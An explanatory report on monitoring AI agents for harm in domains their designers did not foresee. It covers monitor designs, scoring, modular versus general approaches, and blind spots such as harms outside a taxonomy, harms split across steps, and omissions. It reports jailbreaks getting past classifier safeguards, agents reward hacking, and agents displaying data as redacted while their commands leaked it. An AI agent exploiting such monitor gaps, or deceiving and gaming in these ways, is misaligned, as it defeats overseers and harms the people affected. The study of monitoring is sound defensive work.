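# Monitoring general-purpose AI agents for harmful actions in unanticipated domains

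## What does it mean to monitor an agent in a domain nobody planned for?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to pursue a goal, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that plans and reasons in a loop, with tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. A user asks in ordinary language for a bug fix or a lower electricity bill, and the agent works out the steps. A general-purpose agent can do this across many kinds of task, including kinds its makers never listed. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and observations in one task.

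A monitor is a second system that reads an agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and flags or blocks actions it judges harmful. It is one of several guardrails that developers can put around agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent ecosystem that generally lacks standardised safety practices while agents become more powerful and more common.

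A monitor's designers need some idea of what harm looks like, but a general-purpose agent can act in domains they never thought about. A domain is unanticipated if the designers wrote no category, rule or training example for it. Whether a monitor can still detect harm there depends a good deal on the type of monitor.

### Narrow and general monitors

A special-purpose monitor, or module, detects one specified kind of harm, such as help with cyberattacks. A developer who wants to detect more kinds runs several modules side by side, and the list of harms they cover together is the harm taxonomy. A general monitor is not limited to such a list. Today it is usually a language model with written instructions (a prompt), and it may use any of the model's knowledge to judge any action.

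Guard models are hard to classify. A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to mark text or agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its labels usually follow a taxonomy, but the underlying model learned about many other things before fine-tuning, and only testing can show how much that wider knowledge still affects the labels.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, which describe how each company will test and control its most capable models, concentrated on a short list of risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities, and autonomous behaviour by the models. These frameworks cover more than monitoring, but they tend to drive what companies monitor. In 2025, three leading developers adopted stronger protections,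 including real-time monitoring, because their tests could not rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon.

### What a monitor can read, and when it can act

Bengio and colleagues list five things that can be monitored: the hardware, the inputs to the model, its internal computations, its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer) and its outputs. For an agent, the outputs include the commands it sends to its tools. These sources can provide quite different information about the same event. A request to save energy looks harmless, the command that follows may be a device name and a number, and the reasoning may or may not explain the number. None of the five contains the command's consequences before it runs, so the monitor has to infer them.

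A monitor's options also depend on when it checks an action. If it checks beforehand, it can block the action or hold it until a person approves, and some developers now require users to confirm an agent's plan before it proceeds. This slows every step, and the monitor has to work from an unfinished trajectory. A monitor that checks afterwards has more to read and can log the event, flag it for review or trigger a shutdown, but it is too late to prevent a file deletion or a payment. Bengio and colleagues add that the speed of agents and the complexity of their environments make oversight harder, which affects both kinds of check.

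### How to score a monitor

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 trajectories, of which 50 are harmful. The counts here are made up for the arithmetic.

| Trajectories | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, of a listed kind | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Harmful, in an unanticipated domain | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (19 of 950, or 2%). Many papers also report precision, which is the share of flags that are correct (40 of 59, or about 68%).

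Many monitors give a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the monitor gives only flags, a pair of one harmful and one harmless case counts as 1 when only the harmful case is flagged, and as a half when both or neither are flagged. The table has 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. The monitor ranks 40 × 931 = 37,240 of them correctly and ties on 10,070, so the AUC is (37,240 + 5,035) / 47,500 = 0.89.

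That figure is respectable, but it hides the middle row. Recall is 89% on the listed kinds of harm and zero in the unanticipated domain, where the AUC, computed against the same harmless cases, is 0.49, slightly worse than chance. If the testers had left out the five cases from that domain, the overall score would have been higher. A single recall figure is therefore of little use unless readers know which harms the testers included.

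### Two monitors from 2023

Two early systems show the difference between a narrow and a general monitor fairly clearly. Both are outdated, and their results are not evidence about current models.

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes ChemCrow, an agent that connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to 18 tools, mostly for chemistry. It planned syntheses, including one for an insect repellent, and ran them on a robotic platform at IBM. When a user asks ChemCrow for a synthesis, two checks run automatically. The first looks up the molecule's registry number in the schedules of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and in the export-control list of the Australia Group, a body that coordinates such controls between states. Execution stops if the number is on either list. The second check queries PubChem, a public chemical database,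 and returns a warning or an error if the molecule is rated "Explosive".

ChemCrow's fixed checks require no judgement. A look-up takes little compute and gives the same result every time, and an inspector can read the list. But a dangerous compound that is neither listed nor rated explosive passes both checks. A list of chemicals also can't screen the Python code that ChemCrow could write and run with another of its tools. A separate safety tool summarised hazards for the user and let GPT-4 fill gaps in the database from its own knowledge, as long as it said so, but only the fixed checks could stop a synthesis.

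AutoGPT, an open-source agent of the same year, could browse the web, write files and run code for almost any purpose. Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, wanted to test it on the open internet without doing damage. They saw their approach as close in spirit to ChemCrow's, with one difference: for a general-purpose agent they could not assume a fixed monitor for a single domain. Their AgentMonitor worked in three steps:

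- A simple program lets through any output that requests no web or file action.
- For everything else, a prompted GPT-3.5 model receives the task, the proposed action and the agent's stated "thoughts", along with the agent's previous response, the contents of any file about to run and four worked examples.
- The model writes out its reasoning and a safety score from 0 to 100. If the score falls below a threshold, which the authors tuned to 68, the test halts before the action runs.

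AgentMonitor reached a recall of 98.3%, a precision of 82.1% and an AUC of 0.982, but these excellent scores are partly explained by how the test set was made. The researchers collected 1,965 real AutoGPT outputs and inspected 100 by hand. They found one that had strayed from its task and none that was unsafe, so they treated the whole set as harmless. They then wrote 57 bad outputs (30 unsafe, 27 off-task) and used them to replace a random 30% of the real ones. That required nearly 600 substitutions, so each bad output appears about ten times, probably in both the training and the test portions.

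The share of bad cases also affects how often a monitor's flags are correct. The published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 9%. The hand inspection found one bad output in a hundred. At that rate, only about one flag in ten would be correct for a monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate.

For unanticipated domains, the bigger limitation is that all 30 unsafe outputs were written to breach the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems, the standard trio of information security. The monitor was designed to be general but was tested on only one field of harm. It also relied on four worked examples in its prompt. Without them, recall fell to 93.4% while precision rose to 90.9%, and a review of the failures concluded that the examples had "failed to cover the full range of possible attacks". Prompt examples can therefore reintroduce a designer's list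 of anticipated harms into a monitor meant to work without one.

### Three senses of "unanticipated"

The word covers three situations, and evidence about one of them may not carry over to the others.

In the strict sense, an "unanticipated domain" is a field of action that the agent's designers wrote nothing about. For example, they had office software in mind, but the agent is running a boiler.

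Designers may plan for a field but miss a kind of harm within it. For example, one of the bad outputs that Naihin and colleagues wrote has the agent make a partial backup when the user wanted a full one. A module trained only on break-ins and malware would have no label for that, even though its training data included many computer commands.

A known harm can appear in a form that was absent from the monitor's training. For example, a monitor that learned to recognise weapon recipes written as prose in a chat window may miss one written as a series of commands to a laboratory robot. Agents seem to have a related weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models working as chatbots. This may be because what a model learns about refusing in conversation carries over only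 partly to tool use.

Unfamiliar formats are by far the easiest of these to test, because a researcher can take a known attack and rewrite it in a new format. A good result on rewritten attacks is useful, but it doesn't show what the monitor would do about the boiler.

### A constructed case: the hospital's hot water

Suppose a hospital gives an agent access to its building controls and tells it to cut the energy bill. The agent lowers the storage temperature of the hot water from 60°C to 45°C. *Legionella*, a group of bacteria that can cause severe pneumonia, multiplies in the tank and pipes, and patients breathe it in with the spray from taps and showers. The agent's monitors cover only cyberattacks, fraud, weapons and privacy violations.

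The temperatures are realistic. *Hot and cold water systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets a minimum of 60°C for stored hot water and, in healthcare premises, 55°C at the outlets within a minute. *Monitoring Building Water*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives 25 to 45°C as the range in which *Legionella* grows best, and 49°C as the temperature below which it may grow in warm water. The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the whole range for growth at 20 to 50°C. A tank at 45°C is therefore at the upper edge of the best range for growth, and the water cools further into that range on its way to the tap.

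All four modules give low scores, and each score is correct for the harm that the module covers. The agent uses access that the hospital gave it, so there is no break-in. No money changes hands and nobody is deceived. The command contains no personal data. The weapons module may well recognize *Legionella* as a pathogen, but it is built to detect attempts to make or spread one, and a temperature setting resembles neither.

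HSE also warns of scalding where water leaves the tap above 44°C, especially for the very young, the elderly and people with reduced sensation. A monitor with information about scalds but not about *Legionella* might therefore count storing water at 45°C as a safety improvement, which would be worse than staying silent. Engineers usually address both dangers by storing the water hot and blending it down with a mixing valve close to the tap. Checking whether the agent has kept to its task would not help much either, because lowering the storage temperature is an ordinary way to save energy. AgentMonitor's prompt described actions on the same topic as the task as generally safe.

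Something similar has happened without AI. *Energy Conservation and the Promotion of Legionella pneumophila Growth* (Bédard, Lévesque et al., 2016) describes a 400-bed hospital in Sherbrooke, Canada, that installed heat exchangers to preheat its hot water with waste heat. Within a year, two patients caught legionellosis. The water entering the distribution pipes had been below 55°C, and investigators found the bacterium in 22 of the 25 taps they sampled in the affected wing. The hospital saved between US$700 and US$1,700 a month on energy, while a single hospital stay with the disease costs about US$34,000.

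The paper notes that the same strain had been in the building in 1995 and that the exchanger in the hospital's other wing showed no contamination. It claims only that the device promoted growth and may have contributed to the infections. Nobody suspected the exchangers at first, and the investigators did not sample them until the following summer.

The aftermath in Sherbrooke also suggests that a monitor would have to act early. *Legionella* needs time to multiply, so a reviewer who noticed the new setting the same day could just change it back. After months, resetting the heater is no longer enough. The hospital flushed its taps with very hot water and raised the heater to at least 60°C, but six months later Bédard and colleagues still cultured the bacterium from more than 45% of the taps.

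## Why might a set of special-purpose monitors be enough?

The hospital's four modules missed the danger because nobody had written a fifth one for water safety. A defender of modules can simply propose adding that one, and adding others as new kinds of harm are discovered. The fullest theoretical defence of this way of building AI is about systems that perform tasks, so it must be adapted somewhat before it applies to monitors.

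### General ability as a sum of services

Many writers on AI risk once expected highly capable AI to be a single self-improving agent with broad goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which many task-focused systems together provide the same abilities. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that works on a particular task with bounded results, resources and running time. Under this definition, a translation program is a service no matter how well it translates.

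The obvious worry is that a collection of specialists has nobody for the task that nobody foresaw. Drexler's answer is to treat the development of new services as one more service:

- General intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and so to perform new tasks.
- When people use AI as a tool, each capability corresponds to a service that it could provide.
- A set of services that can develop further services on request is therefore generally intelligent as a whole, even if no single part is.

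"Comprehensive" in CAIS thus means about the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Drexler adds that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer something beyond CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unworkable. This makes the claim hard to refute by counterexample, and it makes the claim depend almost entirely on how well and how quickly the development service works.

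Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space with many dimensions. Similar tasks lie close together, and each service covers a region, like a tile on a floor. A computer can implement this by converting tasks and services into lists of numbers (vectors) and comparing their directions, usually by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. Two random vectors with many dimensions nearly always score close to 0, so a score well above 0 suggests a real match. Drexler cites a search algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

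If no existing service covers a task, a slower system trains a new service to do it. Another system, slower and more expensive still, does the AI research needed to work out how to train that service.

### Wide knowledge, narrow job

A module with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. An earlier report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), however, proposed making advanced AI safer partly by limiting its knowledge. Developers would strip a capable learning system of factual content and then teach each copy only its own specialty. A system for designing hypersonic aircraft, for example, could do without knowledge of politics. The report acknowledged that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system might infer from a sample of everyday knowledge, and that safe components might combine into a risky whole.

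By 2019 Drexler thought that many tasks did not need this rationing. The main example is machine translation. A translator would do better if it knew some history, chemistry and psychology, but its job would still be to take in one string of text and return another. By the same reasoning, a monitor for biological harm could draw on everything ever published about microbiology and plumbing and still output a single score.

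Drexler also suggests training models to predict human approval. News, fiction, law and advice columns contain many examples of people judging what others do, so a model trained on them could give a first estimate of how people would judge an action, even in a novel domain. The estimate will sometimes be poor, but Drexler expects such a model to predict whether people would be concerned at all more reliably than whether they would approve. If it predicts concern but can't confidently predict approval, the system can ask a person. This rule would be useful for a monitor in an unanticipated domain because nobody has to define a category first.

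Drexler points out, however, that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event. An approval model can assess consequences that somebody intended or foresaw, but it may miss unintended ones. Any decent approval model would predict that people would object to giving hospital patients Legionnaires' disease. But if its input says only that an agent plans to lower a tank's temperature to save energy, it may well predict approval, so some other component has to predict that the lower temperature could lead to the disease.

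### From services to monitors

Drexler says fairly little about monitors specifically. His 2019 report lists monitoring deployed systems as one of the services AI could provide. He recommends that AI systems check the plans and actions of other AI systems, and warn or intervene when they find a problem. He also favours using several different critics, since any one of them might expose a bad answer. That a set of narrow monitors would be enough is an inference from these points, and one part of the argument doesn't apply very well to monitors.

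Users usually notice a missing service because they ask for something, such as a translation into Welsh, and don't get it, but a missing monitor can go unnoticed because the other monitors return low scores and the agent carries on. Developing services on demand works partly because users ask for what is missing, so a monitoring system needs another way to find its gaps. It could use the task space to flag any action that lies far from everything in the modules' training data. This would catch actions that look strange, but the hospital agent's command looks ordinary and would probably lie among thousands of harmless examples.

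Another of Drexler's arguments supports the modular approach more strongly. Suppose that N copies of an agent do similar work, and that developers promptly correct the cause of any new error. Only one copy has to make the error before it is fixed for the rest, so the chance that any particular copy makes it is at most 1/N. If 1,000 hospitals each run one copy, that is at most 0.1% per hospital. Developers could expand a set of monitoring modules in the same way, by adding a new module to every copy after each unanticipated error.

 

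This should work best for harms that show up quickly, but the harm from *Legionella* shows up slowly. By the time the Sherbrooke investigators checked the heat exchangers, 999 other agents could have found the same saving.

### What language models changed

Drexler revisited the 2019 report after the release of GPT-4 and judged that its abstract model had held up well, although the technology had gone in an unexpected direction. He had envisioned specialized systems for specialized services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He conceded that this significantly weakened, but did not quite defeat, his earlier argument that one system with such broad abilities would be too complex to be attractive. General agents also looked easier to build than before.

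Drexler still found support for services in how people use these models. Developers adapt a general model to a narrow role with prompts and fine-tuning, and the result is often cheaper and more reliable. Drexler also thought the predicted models of human approval now existed, since a language model can already give a reasonable estimate of whether people would accept a plan.

This means a module can now be a general language model with a narrow job, whereas ChemCrow's fixed checks only looked items up in a list and had no other knowledge. When a module is a general model, "special-purpose" describes its training and instructions more than its knowledge.

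### The engineering case

Narrow monitors have practical advantages that don't depend on any theory of intelligence. To detect one kind of harm, a developer can collect or generate many examples, including harmless cases that look similar. Testers can measure recall and false positives for that harm, and can attack the classifier before release. If something gets through, engineers know which component to retrain and can leave the others alone. A small classifier uses little enough compute to run on every message, and an auditor can compare its decisions with a written definition. This is much harder for a monitor meant to flag "anything harmful", because nobody has a test set for that.

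The leading example comes from the AI company Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built classifiers to stop a chatbot from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the chatbot writes it and can cut it off partway. The training data start from written rules:

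1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of the classes of content that the chatbot may and may not produce. A recipe for mustard is fine, for instance, and a recipe for mustard gas is not.
2. A language model uses the list to generate large numbers of requests and answers in each class.
3. Further prompts translate and rephrase these examples, or rewrite them in styles that people use to get around safeguards.
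4. The developers fine-tune language models on the results, and add other harmless text to keep false alarms down.

The permitted classes do a lot of the work here. Without them, a classifier could score well in training by flagging chemistry in general.

In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a guarded chatbot to answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal method, one that works across many questions. Nobody found one that got the chatbot to answer most of the ten in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But the guarded prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

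The developers then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on ordinary user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the chatbot took 23.7% more compute.

These are good results, but people spent the 3,000 hours testing the prototype, and the low refusal figure is for its successor. When Anthropic opened the newer system to a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal method. Compute also matters if there are many modules. Four separate pairs of classifiers, each adding 23.7%, would nearly double the compute needed. Developers can avoid some of this by putting several harms into one constitution, and two-stage designs from 2026 need much less compute.

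The method comes close to Drexler's service for developing services. Once somebody has named a new harm, a language model can produce much of the training data, so developers don't have to wait for real cases. A water-safety module for the hospital might take days to build. But somebody still has to think of water safety. Sharma and colleagues tested only a field of harm that the developers had chosen in advance, so their results are evidence about known harms in unfamiliar wording.

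### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed CAIS with Drexler several times, agreed with part of it. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he expected AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. He disagreed about what comes afterwards, arguing that powerful services are hard to make individually safe and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

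Many complex tasks don't split into separable parts. Ngo's example was writing his comments, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. He formed that impression from conversations, essays and general background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could hold the impression while another wrote the comments.

Ngo objected to requiring that humans specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how the modules communicate, not to modular AI in general. Systems that learn their own internal structure tend to perform better, and Shah had the same doubt about CAIS. People also use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services turn out to need similar faculties, merging them would be more efficient.

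Ngo's other main objection is that the overseer that combines the modules would need a broad understanding of the world to make them perform well on a new task. It might also need to carry out plans over long periods, and if it had goals of its own, it could use the modules to pursue them.

Ngo guessed that Drexler would reply that the overseer can consist of bounded services. The 2019 report supports that guess, since it counts coordination as a service, and its translation example suggests that a coordinator could have broad knowledge and still do a limited job. The dispute is then about how well a divided overseer would perform compared with a unified one, which neither side could settle by argument.

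Drexler offers one piece of evidence that seemingly indivisible tasks can be divided. In a 2017 translation system, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks from a pool of thousands. The networks started with identical designs and specialised during training, without anyone assigning them roles. This is a fair answer to the claim that such tasks have no parts. But Ngo doubted divisions written by people, and a harm taxonomy is one. The example helps less against that objection, because the roles were learned and some were so peculiar that no designer would have written them down.

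### When the modules only watch

Several of these objections are weaker when the modules are monitors. A classifier that returns a score has no long-term plan, so the worry about a dangerous overseer mostly disappears, although a monitor that can block actions may still do damage by blocking the wrong one. Competition with unified agents also matters less, because a monitor only has to recognize when an agent is running the building badly, not run it itself. As for shared faculties, modules built on the same language model already share them.

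The rule for combining the modules' outputs can also be very simple. The system stops an action if any module flags it. This rule requires no understanding of the world, and it works well when at least one module can detect each harm without help from the others, as is probably the case for a request for a weapon recipe.

It isn't true of the hot water. Suppose the hospital adds two modules that read the tank's temperature. One flags anything below 60°C because of *Legionella*, and the other flags anything above 44°C because of scalding. Together they flag every possible setting. Resolving the conflict requires knowing about the mixing valve. An engineer can build this knowledge into the scalding module by making it read the tap temperature instead, but then the engineer has supplied the broad understanding in advance, for this one case. So Ngo's point about combination still holds, as does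 the point about tasks that don't separate. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had raised a similar problem for modular theories of the mind.

Shah had suggested adding services that would consider how disruptive a new technology might be. Wei Dai, another critic of CAIS, replied in the comments on Shah's summary that there is little training data for such a judgement, and that anything based on narrow AI could easily miss novel consequences. A general-purpose reasoner might do better, but Dai thought that if one existed, AI would already have created many risky technologies and the world would have moved past CAIS. Shah admitted to having no detailed account of how to build the service.

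The second half of Dai's dilemma is less of an obstacle for monitoring. The monitoring problem arises only because a general-purpose agent is already in use, and an operator who can run that agent can usually run a similar model to check what it does.

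## What do special-purpose monitors miss?

Special-purpose monitors can miss five main kinds of harm. Some harms fit no category in the taxonomy. Others fall between two categories, so neither module detects them. Some are spread over many steps that each look harmless. Some result from the agent failing to do something, and others from an instruction that contains nothing harmful for a module to detect. A single incident can involve several of these kinds at once.

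### Harms outside the taxonomy

A classifier for one harm learns to separate examples of that harm from everything else, including every other kind of harm. It is therefore working as intended when it gives a low score to a harm that no classifier was trained to detect.

Taxonomies written for agents leave out many risks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guard model for agents, with a taxonomy that divides risky requests into 24 risks and 160 variants. Its developers compared the taxonomy with three lists from OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software security risks. The taxonomy covers 8 of the 10 risks on the list for language-model applications, 8 of the 17 on a list of threats to agents, and 6 of the 10 on a shorter list for agents. The missing items include failures that cascade from one agent to another and weak isolation of the agent from other systems. These counts don't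 measure the share of actual harm that the taxonomy covers, and OWASP's lists contain only risks that somebody has already named.

Developers can extend a taxonomy to cover new settings. The guard model in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) always labels the same three things: where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. For each new setting, its developers keep these three dimensions and write new bottom-level categories, so covering the settings they know about takes less work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a language model to rate the severity of harm because the possibilities are "too diverse for rule-based classification".

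### The arithmetic of coverage

Overall recall is a weighted sum. For each covered domain, multiply its share of all harm by the recall of its module, then add the results:

Overall recall = (share₁ × recall₁) + (share₂ × recall₂) + …

If modules with 95% recall cover 80% of harm, overall recall is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. Raising every module's recall to 99% would take a lot of engineering, because it means eliminating four fifths of the misses within their domains, yet overall recall would rise by only 3.2 percentage points, to 79.2%. Adding a module that covers a further 5% of harm with 95% recall would add 4.75 points to the original 76%. This calculation assumes that modules catch nothing outside their own domains, which may be too pessimistic, and only experiments can show by how much.

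New modules also bring false alarms. If ten modules make independent errors and each flags 0.5% of harmless cases, the chance that at least one flags a given harmless case is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. With fifty modules it is 22%. Real modules often make the same mistakes, especially if they share a base model, so the total could be lower, with a minimum of 0.5% if they all flag the same harmless cases.

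When harm is rare, a false-positive rate of 4.9% makes most flags wrong, as with AgentMonitor. If one trajectory in 100 is harmful and overall recall is 76%, only about one flag in seven is correct. If the ten modules check each of 20 steps separately, and all their errors are independent, they flag about 63% of harmless trajectories.

### Estimating the uncovered share

The 80% in this example is an assumption, and an operator would want to estimate the real figure. I. J. Good published a rule for a similar problem in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of observations that are the only one of their kind, divided by the total number of observations. If 30 of 200 recorded incidents are the only one of their kind, the next incident has about a 15% chance of being of a kind that nobody has recorded.

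If we treat one of the 200 incidents as the next to occur, it is of a new kind if none of the other 199 is of the same kind. This is true of 30 incidents, so treating each incident in turn as the next gives 30 new kinds in 200 trials.

Two hundred incidents give only a rough estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the rule's worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n for n observations. With 200 incidents, the typical error is up to about 5.6 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 10% or 20%.

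The estimate tends to be too high, which is why Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) recommend it to software developers in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. But it is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at or above the true value in just 53% of samples. They also require records of actual encounters, because a database that merges repeated incidents into one entry would make every kind of incident appear to have happened only once and push the estimate to 100%.

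Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapted the idea to agents. Their method gives an upper bound on the chance of seeing a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often testers check it, so they can stop as soon as it is low enough. The researchers applied the method to 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model identified failures that they then grouped into 538 kinds. At first, when every failure counted as new, about 15% of sessions contained one. The chance of a new kind of failure fell slowly, and the method needed an average of 3,045 sampled sessions to certify that it was below 10%.

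All of this assumes that the next incident comes from the same mix as the recorded ones. Suppose the 200 incidents come from agents that only write code, and the agents then gain access to building controls. If a tenth of the next incidents involve buildings, and all of those are of new kinds, the share of new kinds rises from 15% to 0.9 × 15% + 10% = 23.5%. The 200 records contain no evidence of the extra 8.5 points, so the estimate is too low when agents enter a new domain, which is when the operator most needs it.

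Software testers face a milder version of this problem. *STADS* (2018) applied species-discovery statistics to fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program many generated inputs. The fuzzing tool changes what it tries next as it collects useful inputs, and this biases the estimates. The bias is large at first and shrinks as discoveries become rarer, but it does not shrink this way for agents that keep gaining abilities.

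Li and colleagues can correct for a change in the mix of tasks, but only if they know how much more common each task is in use than in testing and that ratio has an upper limit. For a task that the agent couldn't attempt during testing, the ratio is infinite. They call the problem "hopeless" if the failure rate can change arbitrarily between observations.

The rule has two other limits, even if the agents never change. It counts incidents without regard to severity, so a rare disaster counts the same as a misnamed file. It also can use only incidents that somebody recorded and traced to an agent, which excludes some of the slow harms that monitors are most likely to miss. The rule is still useful as a warning, because an operator with a high estimate certainly has a coverage problem, but a low estimate is weak evidence of safety.

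### Harms between two modules

If an action is stopped whenever any module flags it, only the highest score matters. When two modules each give an action 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the action goes ahead, although two moderate scores together may be good grounds for concern. Adding the scores would catch some of these cases, but would also stop harmless actions that several modules score as slightly suspicious.

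The parts of a harmful combination often score low when monitors check them separately. For example, a photograph of two bottles of cleaning fluid is harmless, and so is the question "Can I mix these to get a stronger cleaner?", but the combination is dangerous if the bottles contain bleach and ammonia. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) collected such pairs of images and text, and the safety filters of GPT-4V and Gemini rated about 95% and 96% of the inputs as safe. Those filters are long outdated, but *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still includes pairs of this kind among its tests. An agent's words can also differ from its actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found agents whose text showed personal data as redacted while the accompanying command contained the real values.

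A fatal accident in 2018 shows what can happen when an object fits none of a system's categories well. In Tempe, Arizona, a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Like a special-purpose monitor, the system had to recognise danger by assigning things to categories. According to the *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* report (2019) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her correctly or predicted her path.

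Uber's self-driving system could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety*. It therefore switched between labelling the woman the car hit as a "vehicle", a "bicycle" and an "unknown object". When it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle, it assumed that she was travelling in the next lane in the same direction as the car. Each change of label also reset the tracking, according to *Blind Spot*, a short article on the crash, so the system didn't use her earlier positions to work out that she was moving into the car's path.

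The classifier was only one cause. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and it criticised Uber's safety culture. The system was also designed not to use emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash. Still, the sensors had detected the danger in time, and a rule that responded to anything moving into the lane would not have required identifying the object.

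### Harms spread over many steps

Some modules check one message or command at a time. Everything *SingGuard-NSFA* leaves uncovered falls outside its single-turn scope. A module with this scope can't detect harm that depends on the number or order of actions.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) lists unbounded retry loops among the harms that agents cause when their operators mean well. In such a loop, an agent keeps resending a failed request to a website. Each request is ordinary, but a million of them can overload the site. Harm can also build up slowly. If the hospital's agent lowered the water temperature by 1°C a week, the temperature would fall from 60°C to 45°C in fifteen weeks without triggering a rule against sudden changes.

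Agents seem to be weaker on longer tasks. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran agents based on 12 models through automatically generated risk scenarios. The agents failed close to 60% of the time in categories such as dangerous actions and reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing what it stands for). They failed less often in categories with clear boundaries, such as giving themselves extra permissions. The study tested agents rather than monitors, but clear boundaries also make it easier to write a module for a category. The easiest modules to build may therefore cover the risks that agents already handle relatively well.

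Giving the module the whole trajectory helps with the retry loop, though guard models tend to struggle with long trajectories. It doesn't help when the harm is spread over sessions or accounts, as in a click farm, where each visit looks genuine. Some developers therefore summarise many sessions together, but the monitor can then miss harm if the summary leaves out relevant details.

### Harm by omission

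*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes an agent that changes a customer's booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking number. A module that looks only for forbidden actions would miss this error. To detect it, the module would also have to check whether the agent took the required steps.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, studied such omissions in programming. They define an obligation as a safety-critical action that the task requires and the agent has not performed. In one real run, an agent added a "Remember me" option to a backup-management program, and its code passed the functional tests. But the agent had not written a server-side check to reject expired sessions, so a login cookie would keep working after it expired. In another example, an agent uses a secret key legitimately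 but never deletes it afterwards.

To see how common this is, the researchers ran agents on SusVibes, a set of coding tasks that tests function and security separately. They considered only runs that passed the functional tests, and used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label the reasons for each security failure. With GLM-5.3, 80.77% of these runs were unsafe. Unfulfilled obligations occurred in 56.92% of runs and forbidden actions in 30.00%, with some runs containing both. A module that caught every forbidden action and nothing else would therefore detect about 37% of the unsafe runs (30.00/80.77). With the other model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it would detect 44%.

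Feng and colleagues then built a test called ObligationBench:

1. They ran agents based on four models on real programming and command-line tasks.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol selected runs that might contain omissions and drafted a list of the missing actions in each.
3. For each task with an omission, they repeated the run until they got one without any.
4. Two experienced software engineers corrected the lists independently, agreeing on the full list in 82.2% of cases, and discarded ambiguous runs.

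The result was 240 trajectories, half with no omissions and half with a total of 339. The researchers asked 14 existing models and ObligationGuard, a model they had trained for the purpose, to list what was missing in each trajectory. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Missing actions named | Trajectories with omissions flagged | Harmless trajectories flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
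| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.97% | 93.33% | 20.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.79% | 90.83% | 20.00% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.15% | 63.33% | 4.17% |
| Qwen3Guard (guard model) | 5.60% | 29.17% | 16.67% |
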